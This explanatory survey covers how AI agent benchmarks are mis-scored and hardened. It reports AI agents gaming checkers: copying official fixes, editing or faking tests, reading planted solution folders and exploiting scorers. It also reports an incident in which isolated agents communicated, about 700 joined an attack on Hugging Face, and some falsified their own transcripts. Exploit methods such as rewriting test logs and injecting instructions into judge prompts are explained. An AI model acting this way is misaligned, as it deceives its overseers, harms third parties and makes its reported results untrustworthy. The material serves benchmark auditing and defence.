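The benchmarks' own checkers had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they reported about two thirds of the success rate the experts found. The most precise of the 12 model judges, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so it overstated success by about a fifth. It sometimes relied on an agent's own account. In one run the agent only put a box of cereal in the shopping basket, but the judge counted the cereal as bought.

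| Checker | Precision | Recall | Reported successes per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own checkers, all five | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o judge, all five | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| WebArena's own checker | 79.0% | 53.8% | 68 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini, on WebArena | 81.2% | 58.0% | 71 |
| WorkArena's own checker | 100.0% | 91.9% | 92 |

The breakdown by benchmark comes from *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which tested WebJudge, its more elaborate model judge, on the same runs. With o4-mini, WebJudge was about as strict as WebArena's own checker. The checkers in WorkArena, a set of office tasks, did much better than WebArena's, probably because they read database records, while many of WebArena's compare strings.

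These errors changed the ranking. WebArena's checker gave GPT-4o 25.6% and Qwen2.5-VL 29.5%, but the experts gave them 42.3% and 33.3%.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes a review of 150 failed runs, in which 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 16 runs the checker had rejected good work, and in seven the task was broken. Five of the 23 WebArena verdicts (21.7%) were wrong. In *AgentRewardBench*, WebArena's checker rejected 46% of good runs, which works out to about 24% of the runs it marked as failed. The close match isn't independent confirmation, since the 23 WebArena runs came from the same collection as those in *AgentRewardBench*.

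On OSWorld, the checkers gave the wrong verdict on 10 of the 57 failed runs. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) also found errors in OSWorld's checkers while testing a judge that picks the best of several attempts. The judge's accuracy was 78.4% according to the checkers, but 92.8% after people inspected the cases where the two disagreed. Inspecting only disagreements overstates the judge's accuracy, because mistakes the judge shares with the checkers still count as correct.

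Later judges are better but still make many mistakes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared several on 246 human-labelled runs. The best judge's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.64 on one part of the set and 0.58 on the other. Two older judges improved only modestly when run on a newer model, GPT-5.2. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) inspects the application before writing its checks and can return no verdict. On OSWorld its precision was 80.3%, compared with 68.2% for an ordinary model judge, but it gave a verdict on only 78% of runs.

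A judge may give identical work different scores. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, gave one judge three copies of the same work, and it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. Programmatic checkers are consistent, but they can still be wrong. For each of 38 office tasks, the researchers changed the most important number in a correct document. None of the checkers that coding models had written for these tasks failed the altered document, and 25 gave it full marks.

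### Which way a correction can move a score

A study can find grading errors only in the runs it re-grades. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers examined every failed run and changed a verdict only when the evidence clearly showed the agent had done the task. They did not re-grade passes in the same way, so their corrections can only raise a score.

The four code studies did the opposite and re-graded only patches that had passed, so their corrections almost inevitably lower scores. An agent that fixed Pylint properly but failed because its patch had no function called `get_annotation` still gets no credit. A corrected score such as the 62.2% in *SWE-ABS* may therefore be too low, even if every rejection was right.

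## Agents built to pass without doing the work

Re-grading can find only the wrong passes that agents happened to produce. A more direct way to test a checker is to build an agent that tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, the checker has a flaw, even if no ordinary agent has benefited from it.

### An agent that does nothing

The simplest agent of this kind returns empty responses. Zhu and colleagues ran one on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% that an agent based on GPT-4o had scored.

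An agent that does nothing passes tasks where it should refuse the request, because the checker counts an unchanged database as success. Zhu's *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* gives the example of a customer who wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket and declines, but an empty response passes too. In the earlier notation, the set of required changes $R$ is empty, so an agent that makes no changes satisfies $R \subseteq \Delta \subseteq A$. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the shop set.

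The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the refusal tasks, or it would have scored at least 38%. Its 35% score therefore doesn't show how well it did on the other 62% of tasks. It completed only about 7% of those if it passed four fifths of the refusal tasks, but about 26% if it passed half. The flaw can also inflate a published score without any dishonesty, since an agent that crashes or gives up on a refusal task still passes it.

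### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist found

The empty agent came out of a wider review in which Zhu and colleagues applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten benchmarks. The checklist has three parts:

- Task validity, with questions such as whether each run starts from a clean environment and whether the agent can reach the answers.
- Outcome validity, with separate questions for string matching, model judges, program tests and comparisons of final states.
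- Reporting, which covers whether the developers disclose known flaws, give statistical uncertainty and include baselines such as people and trivial agents.

Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. Zhu and colleagues also ran experiments to measure how much some of these flaws could change a score.

| Benchmark | Assumption that failed | Effect on the score |
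|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An unchanged database means the agent refused the request | 38% for doing nothing |
| WebArena | An answer that contains the right string is right, and the model judge rejects empty answers | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | The agent can't alter the tests | 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (fast programs for graphics chips) | Varying the input numbers, but not their arrangement, exposes faulty programs | About 31 points too high |
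| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites keep their layout | 28 points too low for one agent |

WebArena's model judge accepted an empty reply to tasks whose correct answer is "N/A". SWE-Lancer stored its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent couldn't read the tests without the password, but it could replace them with tests that always pass.

The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications. The benchmark had given credit for one kind of attack if a particular command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never executed it. According to Zhu and colleagues, this overstated agents' success by 32.5%. *CVE-Bench v2.0* announces the corrected release.

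But a checklist depends on the reviewer noticing the problem. Zhu and colleagues rated SWE-bench Verified's evaluation process as secure. Less than a year later, another team passed all 500 of the benchmark's tasks without fixing any bugs.

### BenchJack's rules and the flaws it found

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that attacks benchmarks automatically. A coding agent reads a benchmark's source code and looks for flaws. It then writes an exploit, a program meant to pass as many tasks as possible without solving them, and runs it to count how many it passes.

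Each exploit had to run the benchmark in the official way, with its normal scaffold or a minimal one. It could not modify the benchmark before the run, use memorised answers or rely on anything a model could not see or do during an ordinary evaluation. Without these rules, the results would show only that people can cheat on a test they control.

Two of the exploits seem to have stretched the rules. On WebArena, the same fake model served as both the agent and the judge, although a real agent doesn't control the judge. This probably made little difference, because the exploit had already read the stored answers, which a real judge would usually accept. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the exploit downloaded public data to reconstruct the hidden answers, although BenchJack's instructions forbade downloading files.

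BenchJack sorts flaws into eight classes. The examples below include three more benchmarks: NetArena, which covers managing computer networks; FrontierSWE, which covers very long programming jobs; and SkillsBench, which covers coding skills.

| Flaw class | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and checker not isolated | In SkillsBench, the agent can replace programs that the checker later runs |
| Answers within reach | NetArena's public repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
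| Checker runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench's database checker could execute an answer as a program |
| Model judge open to instructions | WebArena puts the agent's answer into the judge's prompt, where it can tell the judge to pass it |
| Weak string matching | In WebArena, one long list of numbers and common words matches many short answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench treats some crashes of its scoring program as something other than a failure |
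| Trust in output the agent can alter | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can write |
| Unnecessary permissions | AgentBench gives a database container control over other containers on the same machine |

BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten benchmarks. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Its exploits needed only one or two of the benchmark-wide flaws to get near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit passed all 300 database tasks but none of the other 603, because it used a flaw in the database checker. AgentBench was harder to break with a single exploit mainly because it has several separate checkers.

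Only some of these passes were false. The MLE-bench exploit submitted the correct labels, so its high scores were accurate even though the agent hadn't done the work. On SWE-bench Verified, the bugs were still there, so every pass was false.

### How a patch could change its own test results

SWE-bench requires every listed test to pass, but its harness learns the results only from a log that the test program prints. If $\hat r_t(s)$ is the result that the log gives for test $t$, the checker really computes

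$$c(s) = \prod_{t \in F \cup P} \hat r_t(s).$$

This check is sound only if the reported result $\hat r_t(s)$ equals the true result $r_t(s)$. A patch can make them differ because the harness restores only the test files that the original fix changed and leaves in place any other files that the patch adds. Python's usual test program automatically loads certain configuration files, so a patch could add one that changes every reported result to a pass. Each factor in the product would then be 1, whatever the code does.

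Better tests don't protect against an exploit that rewrites the log, which would pass them as easily as the original tests. The extra tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected thousands of wrong patches, but those were genuine attempts that failed, and their logs were accurate.

### Why some patches held

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair each benchmark, then retried the original exploit, which now passed almost no tasks. They next ran BenchJack on each repaired benchmark to look for a new exploit.

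| Benchmark | First exploit | New exploit after one repair | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | A list of likely answers still matched some tasks |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | Waiting, then declaring failure, still passed impossible tasks |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | Some operating-system checks ran in the agent's environment |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100% | 23% | Some Python patches could still alter test results |
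| NetArena | 99% | 69% | The agent's code ran in the checker's process |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | Ordinary project files could do what the blocked files had done |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | Agent and checker shared a container |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | The agent could replace the program that ran the tests |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | Public data still revealed the hidden answers |
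| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | Agent and checker shared a container |

The first repair more than halved the share of exploitable tasks on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of a repair's success was whether the checker read data from a process, container or user account separate from the agent's. Without that separation, the agent can interfere with almost anything the repair adds. Terminal-Bench's repair, for example, put secret random markers at the start and end of the test output. The markers showed that the output had come through the right channel, but the agent had already replaced the program that produced it.

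Keeping the answers away from the agent doesn't help if it can get them elsewhere. MLE-bench's repair moved the hidden answers out of the agent's container, but the exploit still recovered them from public data.

Wang and colleagues continued for three rounds on the four benchmarks that had responded best. WebArena and OSWorld reached zero, and AgentBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended below 10%. They did not continue on the other six, which they argue have to be redesigned.

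A rate of zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit, but a better attacker might still find one. Some repairs may also have blocked honest agents. In the first round, one OSWorld repair gave a score of zero on every task whose expected result came from the agent's own machine. Another accepted a declaration of failure only after three other actions, so an agent that immediately recognised an impossible task would fail. Repairs also have to be tested on correct work, because a checker that rejected everything would block every exploit.

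### Repairing checkers without rejecting good work

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) use three agents to harden benchmarks in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. The hacker looks for a way to pass without doing the task, the fixer changes the checker to block it, and the solver attempts the task honestly. The system keeps a change only if the solver still passes, and the hacker then attacks the new version.

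The researchers first measured how many tasks needed repair by giving three leading models 1,968 terminal tasks and instructing them to pass without solving them. The models could not see the checkers. They succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), with a model judge separating exploits from honest solutions. One task required the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. In one run, the agent instead replaced the program that reports the resolutions with one that printed the expected text.

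The models found exploits for 13 of 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a far smaller share than BenchJack's 100% on Terminal-Bench. BenchJack could read the checker's code and needed only one exploit that worked on every task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 47 of 89 for what appears to be the same audit, with the same three models and the same 3,632 exploit runs. The difference may come from how the two papers treated tasks that appear in several benchmarks. Both counts are uncertain until someone reconciles them.

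The repair loop worked best on KernelBench, where all the tasks share one checker. Without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks succeeded 76% of the time before the repairs and never afterwards. When the researchers gave it descriptions of publicly known exploits, the repairs reduced its success rate from 62% to zero.

But the repaired checker also rejected every honest solution. To save time, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution in place of the solver. The reference solution didn't use the standard method of submitting a program, so it kept passing after the fixer blocked that method. In the earlier formula, $f$ was 1 and $g$ was 0, so $1 - f - g$ was zero and the score carried no information. The researchers then had the fixer relax the excessive checks, which raised the pass rate for honest attempts to 98%, and the checker still blocked the tested attacks.

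Terminal-Bench's tasks vary more, and the results were weaker. Over 77 tasks, the success rate of unhinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39% to 17%, and that of known exploits fell from 50% to 39%. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%, so the loop had removed some false passes but added some false fails. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. This stopped agents from faking a result, but it also rejected solutions that used a slightly different, reasonable formula. A single honest run by the solver doesn't test whether every other valid approach still passes.

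### Moving the checker first

Zeng and colleagues first separated the checker from the agent. When the agent finishes, their system copies only the expected output into a fresh environment and grades it there. The hacker and fixer then improve the checker and the list of files to copy. Before accepting a change, the system reviews it, replays known good solutions and has an agent solve the task again from the start. SWE-Bench Pro V2 also isolates its grading.

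The table gives pass rates for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. A model judge confirmed that the successful attacks were not honest solutions.

| Version | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks with the checker visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separation only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Repair loop only | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
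| Both | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Both, but no tests of good work | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Separation was far more effective than the repair loop against known exploits, most of which depend on tampering with the environment. Together, the two measures reduced every kind of attack and lowered honest passes by about two points. Leaving out the tests of good work made the checker slightly harder to exploit but lowered honest passes by another 20 points.

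In the last column, an attacker who could read the final checker still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. Separating the checker from the agent protects the checker's code, but the checker still has to read the agent's files and sometimes run them. In a task to repair the astronomy library Astropy, the hacker first replaced the tests, then disabled the functions they used, and then returned prepared answers for the test cases. Public benchmarks usually publish their checkers, so a model trained on the code, or an agent that finds it online, may have some of the same advantage.

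Claude Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks without hints across Terminal-Bench, KernelBench and SETA (a large set of automatically generated terminal tasks). After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts to exploit 201 of them (68%). Three attempts are too few to show that those tasks are now safe, because an exploit that works one time in five would fail three times in a row about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 51\%$).

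Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the checker. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover its contents. Zhong and colleagues point out that ordinary deletion looks the same from inside the container, so no check of the final state can distinguish the two.

### What a benchmark permits and what agents do

None of these exploit rates measures how much of a published score is unearned. Suppose an agent uses an exploit in a share $h$ of its runs, and the exploit passes with probability $e$. In its other runs it succeeds honestly with probability $p$, and the checker makes no other mistakes. Then

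$$\text{observed rate} = (1-h)p + he,$$

which exceeds $p$ by $h(e-p)$. BenchJack shows that $e$ can be close to 1, but it doesn't measure $h$. If $p$ is 60% and $e$ is 1, the score is accurate when $h$ is zero, 2 points too high when $h$ is 5%, and 12 points too high when $h$ is 30%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show models using these exploits in ordinary evaluations, and that models might find some of them hard to construct. The 16% that Zhong and colleagues report isn't an estimate of $h$ either, because it is a share of tasks and they instructed the models to cheat. Still, nobody can assume that $h$ is zero. Zhong and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks.

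The people running the test may also cheat. Zhong and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, in which an agent uses only the access a normal evaluation gives it, from cheating by a developer who supplies the answers through the scaffold. A better checker can reduce reward hacking, but it can't stop a developer who controls the whole run.

To measure $h$, researchers have to observe agents that nobody has told to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known flaws in Terminal-Bench's tasks, along with code that records when an agent uses one, so no person or model has to interpret each trajectory. The count covers only the planted flaws, though, and an agent that ignores them may still exploit a flaw the designers don't know about.

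## What recorded runs show agents doing

The share of runs in which an agent cheats without being told to, called $h$ above, has to come from records of ordinary runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published one of the first counts in June 2025. OpenAI's o3 hacked the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench but only 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) relays METR's suggested explanation that on RE-Bench the agent could see the scoring function, the program that turns its work into a score.

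This is plausible, because an agent that can run the scoring program can look for weaknesses in it and check that an exploit works before submitting. But the two benchmarks differ in other ways. RE-Bench has only a handful of long research tasks, so one or two that are easy to exploit could produce most of the 30.4%. Its scores are also open-ended, so an agent always has something to gain from another exploit.

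A fair comparison would keep the tasks the same and change only what the agent can see. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) came close in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests of coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. When they hid those tests, the pass rate fell to nearly zero. That result was almost guaranteed, since an agent can't tailor its code to a contradiction it doesn't know about. Agents may still try to cheat when the tests are hidden, even if this kind of cheating no longer works.

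### How two opposed judges label a pass

Luo and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, examined 3,810 passing runs in 29 groups, each consisting of one model's runs on one benchmark. Because they left out failed runs, they measured the share of passes that come from exploits, which differs from $h$. With the symbols used earlier, it is

$$\frac{he}{(1-h)p + he}.$$

If an agent exploits the benchmark in 30% of its runs and passes all of them, then honestly passes 60% of the rest, 42% of its passes come from exploits.

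A program first searches each run for suspicious signs, such as commands that read the repository's history or contact outside websites. A language model then reads the run, the program's flags, the checker's output and the submitted work, and labels the pass legitimate (the default) or unearned. An unearned pass is also a "violation" if the run contains evidence that the agent used a specific exploit or misrepresentation, that it chose to do so deliberately, and that the exploit or misrepresentation was connected to the grade.

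A second judge then argues the opposite case. If the first judge called the pass legitimate, the second tries to show a violation without seeing that verdict. If the first judge called it unearned, the second sees the first judge's reasoning and checks whether the evidence supports it. Another model settles any disagreement. Disagreements changed the outcome in 7.9% of cases.

In one violation, an agent assigned to write tests downloaded the project's own version of the test file and copied its structure and expected values. In another run, an agent passed with seven working tests but put them in a new file instead of the existing one the task required. The judges called this pass unearned but not a violation, though someone who only wanted working tests might call it earned.

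*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software jobs, replaces such labels with a suspicion score from 0 to 1, which separates agents that looked for an exploit from those that used one. A score of about 0.3 means the agent took a first action that looks like an exploit, such as opening a solution file. A score of 0.85 or more means the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass.

The human check on Scale AI's judges covered only 39 runs. Two of the researchers labelled them independently and agreed on 31, and the judges matched them on all 31. But these were the clear cases, and the other eight had no agreed answer to compare with. Even on clear cases, a judge with a 9% error rate would get all 31 right about one time in 20. Whenever the two researchers disagreed, the same one was harsher, so a different choice of labeller could have shifted the rates.

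### The rise and fall of violations on SWE-Bench Pro

Violation rates were highest on the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, where many agents copied the official fix from the repository's history. The coding-tool company Cursor found similar copying in its own audit. In the table, the violation rate covers tasks that the compared models passed. The last column, calculated from Luo and colleagues' counts, excludes every task with an unearned pass of either kind.

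| Model | Tasks passed | Violation rate | Tasks passed with no unearned pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66 of 70 | 24% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 52 of 70 | 73% | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 of 70 | 11% | 46% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 of 104 | 2% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 of 104 | 68% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 of 104 | 0% | 88% |

Fable 5 passed 74% of tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 51%, but excluding unearned passes reverses their order, with Fable 5 at 19% and Fable 5.1 at 46%. The 19% probably understates Fable 5's ability, because it might have been able to write the fixes it copied.

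Some of the fall to 11% is a selection effect. The rate counts only tasks a model passes, so a task drops out if a model stops copying and fails it instead. Suppose a model passes ten tasks, six of them by copying. If its successor passes only the other four, the violation rate falls from 60% to zero, although the new model is no better at fixing bugs. Fable 5's rate was based on 49 tasks. Fable 5.1 did not pass 13 of them, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's rate was 67%. Selection therefore explains about 7 points of the 62-point fall.

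The unequal setups are a more serious problem. Some groups of runs may have had access to the repository's history or the internet while others did not, and Luo and colleagues did not equalise that access. They don't attribute the fall to better-behaved models because a change in access may have contributed to it. The Anthropic models also ran in a different scaffold from the OpenAI models, which makes comparisons between the two companies' models unreliable.

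Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task, and a violation in any passing attempt counted against it. The other models in the table had one attempt. If Opus 4.7 passed every time and its attempts were independent, its 24% corresponds to about 9% per attempt, so the rise to Fable 5 may have been even steeper than the table shows.

Two OpenAI models passed all 104 of their tasks, although reported scores for GPT-5 on the public set are between 23% and 42%. The tasks were presumably not a random sample, so the 68% is not a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex also had 29 unearned passes that the judges did not class as violations. If both kinds are counted, OpenAI's rate rose from 30% to 70%, a smaller change than the rise from 2% to 68% for violations alone.

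On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol had a violation rate of 13%, and every other model's was below 5%. Fable 5's violation rate was 1.5% on that benchmark but 73% on SWE-Bench Pro, a gap as wide as the one METR found for o3. No single value of $h$ describes a model, because the rate also depends on what the benchmark lets the agent access.

### Closing one route and leaving another open

Luo and colleagues followed three tasks through repair. In one, an agent working on the automation tool Ansible had found the official fix in the repository's history and copied it. The task's settings also identified the fix, but in a field the harness never used, so deleting it there would have changed nothing. The repair had to remove the fix from the agent's container, and agents then passed the task without copying it.

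Another task asked for a software description of an industrial robot. Three models had downloaded a published description, each from a different place. Blocking those addresses would have left any other copies available, so internet access was removed from the task. In nine new attempts, three by each model, the only pass was one by Fable 5.

Replaying the old exploit isn't enough to test a repair, as the remaining case shows. An early repair removed the fix from the repository's history, and the recorded command for reading it no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test was still elsewhere in the container, and one of seven new runs read it. After the researchers removed the copy, one run in another set passed honestly and none accessed the hidden material. As with the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks, a few clean runs are encouraging but don't prove that the repair is complete.

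### How reliably a model can read a run

These studies use language models to read the records because there are too many long ones for people to read. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, a set of 169 research runs that contain reward hacking. The median run has more than a million characters and 264 commands, but only one command that hacks the score. The researchers inserted the hacks in 128 of the runs because agents in their early experiments rarely hacked when the instructions prohibited it.

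*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such reading works. The team, which included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, built scanners for four kinds of benchmark flaw. Each scanner is a language model given a detailed prompt and asked to rate a run from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a flaw that affects whether the agent passes). The table compares ratings of 2 or more with human reviewers' verdicts.

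| Flaw | GPT-5.4: share of flaws found | GPT-5.4: share of flags that were right | Claude Sonnet 4.6: share of flaws found | Claude Sonnet 4.6: share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within the agent's reach | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

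The figures for broken tools are based on only 10 confirmed cases. The human reviewers also saw the scanners' output before giving their own verdicts, which may have made them agree with the scanners more often.

The scanners found real flaws. In a Django task from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the repository's history and reproduced it, including the programmers' comments. In one task from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the agent must give the labels of two lines in a plot. The script that draws the plot contains those labels, so an agent could answer without running the analysis.

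Many false alarms came from scanners misinterpreting a benchmark's purpose. On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the GPT-5.4 scanner misclassified ordinary conversation with the customer as leaked information. Scanners may also be unable to settle borderline cases. In CVE-Bench, one agent recalled a program's publicly known secret key from training and used it to break in. Neither the scanners nor the human reviewer could determine whether this was cheating or a legitimate use of knowledge.

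Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many clean runs it takes to rule out a common flaw. If the flaw appears in a share $v$ of runs and a reader detects it with probability $d$, the chance of finding nothing in $n$ runs is

$$(1 - vd)^n.$$

If 5% of runs contain a case ($v$) and the scanner detects 80% of cases ($d$), the probability of finding nothing in 75 runs is just under 5%. To get that probability down to about 5%, a scanner that detects half the cases needs about 120 runs, and one that detects a quarter, as GPT-5.4 did for unclear formats, needs about 240.

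The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but runs of the same task are not. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the report on a model for office work, describes an audit of 4,352 runs that confirmed only four cases of reward hacking, all on one task. An audit of several hundred runs could easily have missed that task. The rate may also be low because, as a precaution, the developers add the grading files only after the agent has stopped.

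In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from a model that read only the task, the trajectory and the outcome. It missed 65% of the runs with reward hacking and flagged 62.5% of the runs without it, for an overall accuracy of 36%. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so a rate this low suggests that the model and the human annotators were using different definitions of reward hacking. Zheng and colleagues conclude instead that a trajectory contains too little information.

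BenchShield also records events from outside the agent's environment, such as which files reached the checker. It gave a verdict in 126 of 144 cases, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. If the other 18 cases count as errors, its accuracy falls to 84%. Many of the cases were replays of known exploits or of reference solutions, which are probably easier to classify than new runs.

### Where BenchShield's 456 runs came from

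Zheng and colleagues also report reward hacking in 69% of the runs they studied, and say this confirms the scale of the problem. The figure covers 456 runs selected from more than 31,000. Nearly all of the 31,000 came from SkillsBench and ClawsBench, but those two benchmarks contributed only 73 of the 456. The other 383 came from automated checks by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3.

The 69% figure does not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary runs or what share of passes are unearned. The sample included only runs with complete records, and some contained exploits that people had deliberately elicited. Reviewers also counted attempts that failed. SkillsBench and ClawsBench supplied 62 confirmed cases, about 0.2% of their 31,482 public runs. This percentage is not an estimate of the true rate, because the researchers labelled only 73 of those runs.

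Recorded runs are useful for studying how exploits happen. In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, the agent has to work out which billing records belong to the same customer. One agent matched them using the records. Another found the hidden answers in a public repository and converted them to the required format. Both got full marks, and nothing in their final files distinguished them.

Agents in this set usually did legitimate work before trying an exploit. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. Checking only the beginning or the end of a run would therefore miss many exploits.

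According to Zheng and colleagues, running the checker in a separate environment would have protected 82–95% of the exposed tasks in four categories of exploit, including access to hidden files and score tampering. It would not have helped with weak tests or with checkers that treat an error as a pass. Zeng and colleagues likewise found that separate checkers blocked most known exploits but still had to judge the agent's files.

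### Tasks designed to expose cheating

Runs are much easier to interpret when researchers build tasks in which cheating leaves an unmistakable sign. *ImpossibleBench* does this by altering tests in one of two ways. It either changes a single expected result, for example from 2 to 3, or keeps the original test and adds a second one that demands a different result for the same input. For the altered SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that both the original fix and an empty patch failed.

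Passing a pair of conflicting tests is firmer evidence of cheating than passing a test with a single changed value, because no program can honestly satisfy both conflicting tests. When only one value is changed, an honest agent might still reach the new result through an unusual reading of a vague issue. Agents could read and edit the tests, which SWE-bench normally hides, and had up to ten tries. They were instructed to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

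GPT-5 still passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests and 76% of those with one changed test value. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected result, or that returned different results for the same input depending on how many times it had been called.

Small changes to the setup could greatly reduce cheating. On short programming puzzles with conflicting tests, the strictest instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench tasks, the same instructions reduced it only from 66% to 54%. Giving agents a formal way to report a faulty task and end the run worked better on the SWE-bench tasks, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The OpenAI models may therefore have done much of their cheating because they had no accepted way to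 give up.

Every pass is a known case of cheating, so these runs can also test the models that monitor agents for it. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short puzzles but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants flaws that leave its tasks solvable. Each flaw is a folder in the agent's environment that contains the reference solution and the tests, and the benchmark logs any access to them. The researchers ran five agents on 89 tasks, without a warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the files.

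| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacking" | "Avoid an information leak" | "Don't access solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

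The general warning in the second column is the most realistic, because a designer can't name a flaw that nobody has found yet. It roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate went up, but each condition had fewer than 90 runs, so the increase could be chance.

The log proves that an agent accessed the files, but not that it meant to cheat. A notice in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 used the files, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. A pass on that run would still be unearned, but it is hard to call the agent deceptive.

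Half of the first hacks under the general warning came in the first quarter of the run, much earlier than in BenchShield's set. An agent can come across a planted folder as soon as it lists its files, while most real exploits take some work to find.

Four of these models cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks the researchers gave them from *ImpossibleBench*. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, the same models cheated in at most 2% of cases. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often in the test with the planted folder and least often on the impossible tasks. A model's cheating rate on one such test is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

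### Agents that went looking for the scorer

In July 2026, a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI produced an extreme case of agents trying to pass impossible tasks. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate, and they published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible by accident, and some began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

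METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each result, although METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check. The incident complicates the explanation for o3's behaviour in 2025. A visible scoring function makes cheating easier, but these agents went to great lengths to find out about one they could not see.

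The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own runs. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsified passages, in which the command shown was not the one the agent had run. Auditors who rely on transcripts therefore need a copy that the agent can't change.

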